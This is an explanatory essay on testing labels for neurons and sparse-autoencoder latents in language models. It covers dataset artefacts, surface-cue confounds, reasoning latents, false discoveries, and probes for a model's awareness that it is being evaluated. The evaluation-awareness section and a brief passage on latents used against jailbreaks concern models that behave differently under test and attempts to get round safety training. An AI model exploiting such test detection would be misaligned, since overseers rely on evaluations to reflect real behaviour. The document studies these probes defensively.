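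Researchers can also test labels in practice by picking units partly by their descriptions and using them as detectors on text that someone has already classified. Shone and Dunlap did this with harmful text. The chosen neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also chose neurons by their top-activating passages and their effects on the output, so the result can't be attributed to the descriptions alone. Still, it shows that what researchers learn about a neuron in a scan can apply to new text.

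### Near misses instead of random text

Suppose a unit labelled "legal contracts" fires on 90% of all legal prose, in a corpus with 1,000 contracts and 4,000 statutes and court judgments. Even if it fires on nothing else, only 900 of the 4,500 documents it fires on are contracts, so its specificity is 20%. When a researcher tests it on 100 contracts and 100 random passages, it fires on 90 of the contracts and almost none of the random passages, since these will usually include no statutes or judgments. Accuracy is about 95%. If the researcher replaces the random passages with 100 statutes, the unit fires on 90 of each, and accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level.

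Statutes are near misses for "legal contracts" because they resemble contracts but aren't contracts. If the unit fires on them, the label is too narrow. To catch a label that is too broad, a researcher needs texts that fit the label, or nearly fit it, but don't make the unit fire. If the unit fires only on leases, for example, testing it on employment contracts and sales agreements would show that the label is too broad.

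Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automated labels for SAE latents tend to be too broad. They searched for near misses, sentences that closely resemble a latent's activating examples but do not activate it, and found that these exposed bad labels better than the usual comparison text. In a wide SAE, dozens of latents may share a label such as "legal language". Texts that activate a similar latent then make good near misses, because a good label has to distinguish each latent from similar ones.

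However, accuracy against near misses does not estimate specificity, because the researcher decides how many statutes to test, and that number may be unrelated to how often statutes occur in real text. A unit that fires on every statute would have a specificity close to 100% in a corpus with almost no statutes, and 20% or less in a law library. A researcher who never thinks of statutes will also not test them. Randomly sampling the passages on which the unit fires helps with both problems. For the legal-prose unit, a hundred such passages would include about twenty contracts and eighty statutes and judgments, which gives an estimate of the specificity in that corpus and suggests a better label.

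## Patterns that hold in one dataset only

A label's specificity and sensitivity can both change when researchers measure them on a different collection of text. A dataset artefact is a pattern that is consistent in one corpus and absent or different in another. Suppose a unit's top twenty passages are all contracts in a web crawl and all weather reports in a newspaper archive. "Legal contracts" is then a fair summary of the web crawl passages, but it is wrong as a label for the unit.

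### Neuron 221

The best-known case is neuron 221 of the 768 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 164,246 questions from the website Quora and measured the neuron's activation at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. The questions with the highest activation were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to the phrasing of the questions.

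They then ran the same model, unchanged, on 58,645 passages from Wikipedia. The top sentences now began with dates, including one about Everton's plans for a stadium in 2006 and another about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top examples described characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher using any one of these corpora would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

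To find out how common this was, the researchers added a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences in four corpora. They assembled sets of ten sentences, which were either the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators checked each set for a shared property, either in content or in form, such as length. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

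Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The patterns were also stronger for neurons, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 in the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. By a standard calculation (the Wilson interval), the result for neurons, 20 out of 25, is compatible with a true rate from 61% to 91%, and the result for random sentences, 4 out of 29, with one from 5% to 31%. The gap between the two is therefore reliable, but the rates for single corpora rest on five to eight sets each, which is too few for them to be reliable. The annotators agreed on a pattern in all 14 neuron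 sets from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six from the novels.

### How one direction picks out unrelated sentences

To see how a neuron can behave like this, suppose a network represents every sentence with two numbers instead of 768, and the neuron's activation is the first number.

| Corpus | Subject of the sentences | First number (the neuron) | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
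| Questions | songs | 5 | 4 |
| Questions | algebra | 2 | 5 |
| Questions | cookery | 1 | 3 |
| Encyclopedia | dated events | 5 | −4 |
| Encyclopedia | rivers | 2 | −3 |
| Encyclopedia | census results | 1 | −5 |

The neuron's top examples are about songs in the first corpus and dated events in the second. The network's representations of these two subjects are far apart, at 8 units, compared with 3.2 for songs and algebra. But songs and dated events differ only in the second number, which doesn't affect the neuron.

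The example depends on two conditions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found signs of both in BERT. First, the corpora have to occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. Second, neighbouring sentences have to be alike in meaning, so that the few at the far edge of a region share a subject whether or not the neuron measures it. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by 0.026 on average for directions with a pattern and by 0.010 for those without.

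That difference is unlikely to be due to chance overall (p = 0.0004), although it was not significant in either Wikipedia corpus alone. The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. I think the overlap is too small to support "mainly", but local similarity does seem to contribute.

The researchers also blame the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. A handful of odd sentences doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left out that 1%, and even when they left out the furthest 10%.

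### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a network might represent a concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common along a certain direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept forms a cluster and does not become steadily more common along any direction.

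In the example above, suppose that proper names become more frequent in both corpora as the first number rises. Proper names would then be a global concept and the best label for the neuron, even though a reader of the top questions would probably label it "songs". If songs became steadily more frequent in the questions as the number rose, but not in the encyclopedia sentences, songs would be a dataset-level concept. If all the song questions sat in one cluster at the edge, songs would be a local concept, and the neuron would peak there only because of the cluster's position.

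To look for global concepts in BERT, the researchers used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts, taking 915 that occurred at least 100 times in each of four corpora. For each neuron, they divided each corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's count rose or fell steadily across all five. Chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time, because only two of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, and about 1.6% had the same direction in all four.

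Only 1.6% of pairs agreed in all four corpora, but the single-corpus rates predict just 0.06% if the corpora were unrelated. BERT's neurons therefore track some things across corpora, but a researcher with one corpus would see many more trends than hold in the others.

### Is the dataset to blame, or the top examples?

Oikarinen and colleagues agree that the choice of dataset matters, and they recommend confirming labels on more than one. But they suspect the problem also arose because the BERT study looked only at the strongest activations. If they are right, checking the other 164,000 Quora questions might have shown that the "song titles" label fails, without a second dataset.

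Neither group ran an experiment that could separate the two explanations. For each neuron, a researcher could write two labels using half of the Quora questions, one from the top ten sentences and one from sentences across the whole range of activations. The researcher would then score both labels by correlation over all activations, on the other half of Quora and on a Wikipedia sample in which the labelled concept is about as common. If the focus on top examples is the cause, the top-ten labels should already score badly on the second half of Quora, and any label that scores well there should also score well on Wikipedia. If the dataset is the cause, even whole-range labels that score well on Quora should score worse on Wikipedia.

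The token counts cover the whole range of activations, not just the highest. By my calculation from the published rates, between 22% and 47% of the steady trends in one corpus recur in the same direction in a second corpus, with the highest rate between the two corpora from Wikipedia. This suggests that the dataset matters even when the analysis doesn't use top-ten lists. The true rates are probably higher, because a token with 100 occurrences has only about twenty in each group, so some real trends will have failed to recur through noise.

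### Mixed corpora

Scanning a corpus that mixes several sources might avoid the problem. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took this approach with GPT-2 and Pythia models. They studied next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match one token in the vocabulary, so that a "go" neuron makes the model more likely to write "go" next. They gave two reasons why the illusion might not affect these neurons. A neuron tied to one token should behave consistently in any context, and their prompts came from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic papers and other sources. Of the 50 sets of top prompts they counted, all drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 46 drew on three or more.

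The first reason is sound for a neuron's output, because the output weights are the same whatever the corpus. But it does not establish which texts make the neuron fire. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, and they did not study weaker activations.

The BERT results suggest a real risk that the top activations in a mixed corpus will all come from one component. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations in one corpus with the top ten in another. In 62% of cases, all ten from one corpus were higher than any from the other, so a top-ten list from the two corpora combined would have come entirely from one of them. Researchers can avoid this by ranking passages separately within each component.

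A mixture also contains only the kinds of text that somebody thought to include. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, raises this objection to Goodfire's recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret. Researchers want to interpret models partly to predict their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters a great deal which prompts and documents the claims rest on. The post suggests repeating the work on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

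The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to test Goodfire's labels further but no evidence that they fail. Some of its suggestions would make strict tests. For example, gibberish contains no contracts, so a unit that often fires on gibberish cannot be a contract detector.

### Latents chosen on one dataset and tested on others

More recent work has looked for the same problem in SAE latents, with mixed results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the text given with it. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages and questions, they found single latents that predicted this correctly about 80% of the time on other SQuAD examples. They then tested these latents on four other datasets.

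Several of the latents did well on equations, where an unanswerable problem contains an undefined variable. A few also did well on a dataset similar to SQuAD and on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved the results on SQuAD but not elsewhere. The model did have good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. The researchers found them in an earlier layer, but a search on SQuAD had missed them.

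Linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations reached about 90% on SQuAD but also did badly on the celebrities, so the weakness is not specific to SAEs. Part of the problem may be the concept itself, because detecting an undefined variable and detecting an unfamiliar name are different tasks, and a model need not have one unit for both.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, report a better outcome. They trained SAEs on a medical search system's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) of academic biomedical articles, and labelled the latents with terms such as "kidney stones" and "quality of life". They found that the labels carried over to five medical corpora that the SAEs had not seen. Two of these also came from the biomedical literature. The other three were more distant, with questions from Stack Exchange and documents from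 web pages and Wikipedia. All five were still medical, though, and "kidney stones" means much the same in a journal as on a website. The result shows that labels can remain accurate across genres within one subject, which is a smaller change than the one from Quora to novels.

### SAEs trained on different text

The corpus used to scan a neuron can affect its label but not the neuron itself, whereas the corpus used to train an SAE also affects which latents there are to label. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, gave an early demonstration of this in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a direction in such models that controls whether they refuse a request. SAEs trained on the Pile could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents, but an SAE trained on chat data did better. Someone who had scanned only the Pile-trained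 SAEs might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measured the dataset's effect across whole SAEs, using SAEs with 12,288 latents trained on GPT-2 small. A latent counted as shared if the other SAE had one with nearly the same direction. Two SAEs trained on the same text from different random starting points shared about 55% of their latents. When the text differed, the share ranged from 29% for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, to 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

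Comparing SAEs trained on the same text from different starting points is essential. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same text and the same model, Llama 3 8B, and found that they shared only 30% of their latents. Without that baseline, a researcher who had trained the second SAE on other text would have attributed the unshared 70% to the change of text.

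Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, proposed training SAEs on text that the model itself generates, on the theory that unfamiliar text produces "fake features". Their results only partly support this. In Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their latents across starting points, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on three collections of instructions. But SAEs trained on the Pile were more consistent than those trained on the model's own text in all five models where the researchers compared the two. The researchers also ran a version of the gibberish test, counting latents that fired on more than a tenth of random token sequences. SAEs trained on self-generated text had fewer of these latents in five of seven models.

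The choice of training data can also make latents look easier to interpret without making the SAE more accurate. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on equal amounts of data from one web corpus, selected either at random or to be as varied as possible. The varied selection gave better automated label scores in 79% of the comparisons, but the random selection better preserved the language model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. A higher average label score is therefore not enough reason to prefer one training set.

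### Testing a label on several corpora

A researcher who wants to rule out a dataset artefact should start with corpora that differ in source, genre and format. For the "legal contracts" unit, these might be a web crawl, a company's emails and court filings. The researcher can check that they differ with a simple classifier, like the one used on BERT. Each corpus also needs to contain some contracts, because the unit's sensitivity to contracts can't be measured on text without any. Novels or gibberish can still be useful for finding firings that the label doesn't explain.

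The researcher should then scan one corpus, write the label and fix the threshold before opening the others. Otherwise, it is easy to stretch the label to cover whatever they contain. A person who had seen all three lists for neuron 221 might have settled on "specific named things", which fits songs, dates and business cards but also much other text. The threshold should be a fixed activation value, because a rule such as "the top 0.1% of each corpus" always produces firings, even in a corpus where the unit hardly reacts.

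It also helps to have a second person label the unit from the new corpus alone, without seeing the first label. If that person writes "dated events" rather than "contracts", the disagreement is obvious, but a matching label still has to pass a numerical test.

Researchers also need to set the rule for agreement beforehand. Specificity is a poor basis for that rule because it depends on how common the concept is. A unit that fires on 90% of contracts and 0.1% of other passages has a specificity of 90% in a corpus where one passage in a hundred is a contract, but only 8% where one in ten thousand is. F1 and correlation have the same weakness. Comparing the two firing rates directly is safer, as is sampling the corpora so that the concept is equally common in each.

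For instance, the researcher might require the unit to fire on at least 70% of contracts and at most 0.2% of other passages. The thresholds depend on what the label is for, but the unit should meet them in every corpus separately. If it fires on 900 of 1,000 contracts in the web crawl and 10 of 100 in the emails, the combined rate is 83%, which hides an almost complete failure on the emails. The samples also have to be large enough, because with 100 contracts, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

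If the unit fails on the emails, "contracts on web pages" may still be an accurate label. But the researcher has used the emails to write that label, so testing it requires a corpus that the researcher didn't use for either label.

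## Patterns set off by wording rather than by the concept

A surface-cue artefact occurs when a unit responds to a word, format or template that accompanies the concept in the chosen inputs, rather than to the concept itself. Suppose a unit fires on contracts in a web crawl, in a company's emails and in court filings. Its label is not an artefact of one dataset, but the unit may still be responding to the word "hereby". A "hereby" detector would look like a contract detector in all three corpora, because many contracts contain the word wherever they come from.

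Testing on a second corpus often exposes a dataset artefact, but an artefact caused by a surface cue can recur in every corpus where the cue and the concept occur together. Ma and colleagues ranked latents for reasoning on two collections of written-out reasoning, one about hard mathematics problems and the other about general questions. In six combinations of model and layer, the two collections shared between 11 and 32 of their top hundred latents. Among the shared latents they examined closely, the researchers found detectors of mathematical notation, formal phrasing and remarks about one's own thinking. To expose such a cue, researchers need some inputs that contain the cue without the concept and others that contain the concept without the cue.

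### Crossing the cue with the concept

The simplest such design has four kinds of passage. For the "legal contracts" label, a researcher could collect contracts with and without the word "hereby", and recipes with and without it. The table gives invented average activations for three units.

| Passages | "Hereby" detector | Contract detector | Unit that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with "hereby" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
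| Contracts without "hereby" | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Recipes with "hereby" | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipes without "hereby" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If most contracts in a corpus contain "hereby" and most recipes do not, a scan mainly compares the first row with the last. That difference is 8 for all three units, so the scan cannot distinguish them.

The two middle rows distinguish the "hereby" detector from the contract detector. To find the effect of the concept, the researcher compares contracts with recipes while keeping the cue the same. For the "hereby" detector, the difference is 8 − 7 = 1 with the word and 1 − 0 = 1 without it, an average of 1. The effect of the cue is the average of 8 − 1 and 7 − 0, which is 7. For the contract detector, the effect is 7 for the concept and 1 for the cue.

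For the unit that responds strongly only to contracts containing "hereby", being a contract raises activation by 7 when the word is present and by only 1 when it is absent. The contract and the word each have an average effect of 4, which could suggest a moderate response to either. Researchers should therefore report the activation for all four combinations as well as the two average effects.

The design controls only for cues that somebody thought of. A contract without "hereby" may still contain "shall" and "the Lessee", and a unit that responds to those words would look like a contract detector in this table.

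### Inserting words into text without reasoning

Ma and colleagues tested the two middle cells separately, using reasoning as the concept. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because it contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must keep firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different vocabulary or style.

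The ranking by Cohen's d covered the first requirement by comparing 64-token passages of reasoning with passages from the Pile. For each of the hundred candidate latents in a run, the researchers listed the tokens and short phrases on which its average activation was highest. They inserted a few of these into 500 Pile passages and compared the latent's activations there with its activations on 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or replacing random words. They then classified the latent by the largest d among the eight.

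| Class | Increase after insertion (d) | Share of latents in the 14 main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score. They report that inserted tokens set off between 45% and 90% of the candidate features in the 14 main runs, and between 43% and 96% across all 22.

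These figures include the weakly token-driven latents. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that an altered passage scores higher than an unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% if insertion had no effect. With 500 passages in each set, an effect of that size would rarely arise by chance, so the weak effects are probably real. But they don't show that the inserted words explain most of what the latent does. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, only one or two of the hundred candidates were strongly token-driven.

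The size of the increase also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In one run on Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on unaltered passages, 550 after a few tokens were inserted and 558 on real reasoning, so insertion closed nearly all of the gap between unaltered passages and real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure it closed only about a third. Inserting randomly chosen tokens would be a useful control, since any odd words at the start of a passage might raise some activations.

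The classification is reproducible. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) repeated one run and put 46, 12, 21 and 21 latents in the four classes, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 originally.

### Writing texts to break the label

A context-dependent latent might still respond to a cue that a few tokens cannot reproduce, such as a sentence pattern. Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples for these latents. They gave it each latent's top tokens and some reasoning passages with the activation on each token, and it proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote five texts that fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

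A text without reasoning counted against the latent if the latent's activation on it exceeded half the highest value on real reasoning. A paraphrase counted against the latent if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini could revise its proposal for up to ten rounds, but stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

The researchers ran this search on 248 latents from the main runs, and none met their criteria. Another 126 analyses in the other eight runs gave the same result.

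In one example of the search, a latent in Gemma 3 4B fired strongly on a passage about sharing 17 candies between two children, in which the writer says what "I need to" consider. It also fired on first-person instructions for assembling a bookshelf. When Gemini rewrote the candy problem impersonally, the latent did not fire, although the new version still contained the calculation that 17 divided by 2 is 8 with 1 left over. "First-person planning language" is therefore a better label for this latent than "reasoning".

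Lin and colleagues added a useful control to the paraphrase test. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning, and calculated how much of the activation each altered version retained:

retention = (activation on altered text − activation on unrelated text) / (activation on original − activation on unrelated text)

For example, suppose a latent's activation is 10 on the original text, 2 on unrelated text, 8 on the paraphrase and 4 on the shuffled version. The original scores 8 above unrelated text. The paraphrase retains 6 of that 8, or 75%, and the shuffled version retains 2, or 25%. If the shuffled version retained more than the paraphrase, the latent would depend more on the words than on what they mean together. Paraphrases beat shuffled text by the widest margin for the latents that token insertion had classed as context-dependent, so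 the two tests broadly agree.

Another proposed measure needs no rewritten text. It is based on how much a small change to each token in the passage would alter the latent's activation. These effects are converted into shares p that add up to 1, and the measure is their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens have equal influence. A latent for the name "Robert" scored about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5. When one token-driven latent and one context-dependent latent were picked at random, the context-dependent one scored higher 73% to 84% of the time. A high score doesn't rule out a surface cue, because some surface cues, such as a formal style, can extend over a whole passage.

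Low scores also helped to expose a different kind of cue, position in the text. Earlier researchers had compared harmful requests on their own with the same requests inside a jailbreak prompt, and used the comparison to choose 25 latents for defending a model against jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues repeated the selection and found that 21 of the 25 fired almost only on the first token of the plain request. The comparison had selected these latents because a request inside a jailbreak prompt no longer comes first.

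### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue detectors from SAEs. In their simplified model, the network's activations on a piece of reasoning are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other term, b·g, stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has overall strength b and varies at random over k − 1 other directions. The SAE already has all the right directions and only has to choose a strength for each, subject to a sparsity penalty λ. The best choice is to bring every strength closer to zero by λ/2, and to use zero for any strength smaller than that.

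Suppose a and b are both 1, the varied content extends over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.7. The content typically has a strength of only 0.1 in each direction, so it survives in a given direction only when it happens to exceed 0.3, about one time in 370. The theorem limits the expected squared strength that remains:

content kept ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

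where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Here u = 3, and the SAE keeps at most 0.3% of the content, compared with 0.7² = 49% of the cue. If the same content extended over only four directions, the SAE would keep about 35% of it.

The theorem shows that the penalty favours whatever is stable, which need not be a word. If all examples of backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another, shared a direction for "revising a plan", an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The model assumes that reasoning has no such shared direction apart from the cue. It explains how an SAE could miss varied content, but whether reasoning in real networks is this varied is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

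### Are the criteria too strict?

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning has the writer working out which car tyre looks low, which involves at least a little reasoning. Some paraphrases also drop content from the original. One latent fired on passages in which a writer plans how to answer a question about multilingual software, but the paraphrase only states that translation is not enough. A latent that detected planning should not fire on that paraphrase. Gemini also made the final classification of each latent, so human judgements of the texts would strengthen the result.

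The search also doesn't measure how often a latent is wrong. Gemini could write up to fifty texts of each kind and needed only three successes, so even a latent that handled 94% of them correctly could fail. This standard is reasonable for the claim that a latent tracks reasoning and nothing else, but too strict for the claim that it is a useful detector. Running the same search on a unit already known to track a concept would show whether any unit can pass.

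Alternatively, the model may not separate reasoning from the way it writes reasoning down. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing latents important for reasoning severely damaged a model's formal mathematical output, and concludes that the model does not handle the two in separate modules. If so, no latent would pass a test that demands reasoning without its usual form. But suppressing important latents might damage many kinds of output, so this result is weak evidence for a specific link between reasoning and formal output.

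Reasoning could also involve many latents, with none of them tracking it alone. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave this open, and their results apply only to single latents selected by contrast. Their 64-token passages may also be too short to contain a whole step of reasoning, such as trying a plan, meeting an obstacle and changing course.

### Does taking the maximum favour cues?

Scoring passages by maximum activation, as Ma and colleagues did, makes latents with a weak but widespread response harder to find, but does not exclude them. Suppose a latent's activation is on average 1 higher at every token of a reasoning passage, and varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2. If the tokens vary independently, averaging over 64 of them gives a d of 4, because most of the variation cancels. Taking the maximum instead gives a d of about 1.1. That would still have placed the latent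 among the top hundred in most runs, where the average d was between 0.7 and 1.0.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested more directly how scoring a document by its maximum activation affects the results. They chose one latent for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, and tested it on 100 new passages of that kind. They also had a language model write two versions of each passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and one that kept cue words but removed the reasoning. They first scored each document by its highest activation on any token. Then they pooled activations within 128-token chunks, took the highest chunk score and reset the firing threshold. For backtracking in one standard SAE, the share of cue-only texts that the latent correctly rejected rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages that it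 detected fell by 31. Results for a second token-level SAE hardly changed. Using the maximum therefore seems to cause some false alarms, but pooling did not make the latent a good detector. Because the researchers kept the same latents throughout, we can't tell from this test whether pooling from the start would have selected better ones.

They also trained SAEs on the average activations of whole chunks of text. On backtracking passages without cue words, a latent from one of these SAEs fired 66% of the time, compared with less than 5% for each of the two token-level SAEs. This suggests that the network carries some information about backtracking beyond the cue words, and that the type of SAE affects whether a single latent captures it. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), token-level latents likewise predicted most properties of a reasoning step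 no better than simple statistical guesses, even when a second model combined them across the step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewrites without cues removed words that had activated those SAEs' latents, while the cue-only texts kept such words. Their combined score averages the share of cue-free reasoning that a latent detects and the share of cue-only text that it rejects, so a latent that never fires scores 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 47% and 26%, and several chunk-level SAEs scored between 59% and 64%. Even the chunk-level SAEs were far from separating reasoning from its usual wording.

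### Prompt format and evaluation awareness

The same confound affects directions that researchers find without an SAE. For example, researchers often look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, by training a probe. This simple classifier learns a direction that separates the model's activations on benchmark questions from those on user requests. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered answer options, so the probe may detect the layout instead.

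Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context independently in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as tests in a casual format. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

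| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe shows the same pattern as the invented "hereby" detector. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout rather than the tone.

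*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the other probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the probe's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. The opening line of an everyday dialogue also gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, so a probe that identifies all such lines as tests may have learned to recognise the dialogue collection. Testing the probe on casual evaluation prompts from another source would help settle this.

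The crossed design is also harder to interpret for this concept because a multiple-choice layout is real evidence that a prompt is a test, whereas adding "hereby" to a recipe does not make it a contract. A model could reasonably classify a reformatted user request as a test, so not all of the 94.5% are clearly errors.

Keeping the layout constant does not remove the problem, because researchers still have to choose words that announce a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or ordinary use. The paper argues that this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary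 use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical task text in each.

Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the wording. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the differences between wordings were largely reproducible when Noël split the test items in half.

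A classifier that used only word counts, not the language model's activations, separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.993. It did equally well on a standard set of harmful and harmless requests that researchers use to study refusal. A high score on either set is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept rather than its wording. Researchers can check for wording cues by running a word-count classifier on their inputs before scanning them, and by testing each candidate on wordings they did not use to find it.

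## Chance findings and comparison with random networks

A researcher who scans 50,000 units for ones that respond to contracts is running 50,000 tests, and some units will pass by chance. Suppose that no unit responds specifically to contracts. For each unit, the researcher compares the activations on contracts with those on other passages and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the unit responded to both kinds of text alike. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. About 5% of the p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the scan will yield about 50,000 × 0.05 = 2,500 false contract detectors. If the network also had 100 real ones and they all passed, they would make up less than 4% of the hits.

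### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 50,000, or one in a million. The chance of even one false hit in the whole scan is then at most 5%. The drawback is that real but modest detectors fail. A unit's difference has to be about 4.9 standard errors from zero, compared with about 2 for a single test. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measured difference.)

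Researchers who can tolerate some false hits often prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false hits among the selected units. It has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values of all m units from lowest to highest.
2. Choose q, the share of false hits to tolerate, and give the unit at rank i the threshold i × q / m.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no higher than its threshold.
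4. Select the unit at that rank and every unit ranked before it.

The table applies this to ten invented units with q = 0.05. The four units that it leaves out have p-values above 0.3.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.030 |

The last p-value within its threshold is at rank 4, so the procedure selects the first four units, even though the third unit's p-value exceeds its own threshold. A Bonferroni correction would select only the first unit, and an uncorrected scan would select the first five.

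The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways, but units in the same layer can be correlated in other ways. A stricter version covers every kind of correlation by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 11.4 for 50,000 units.

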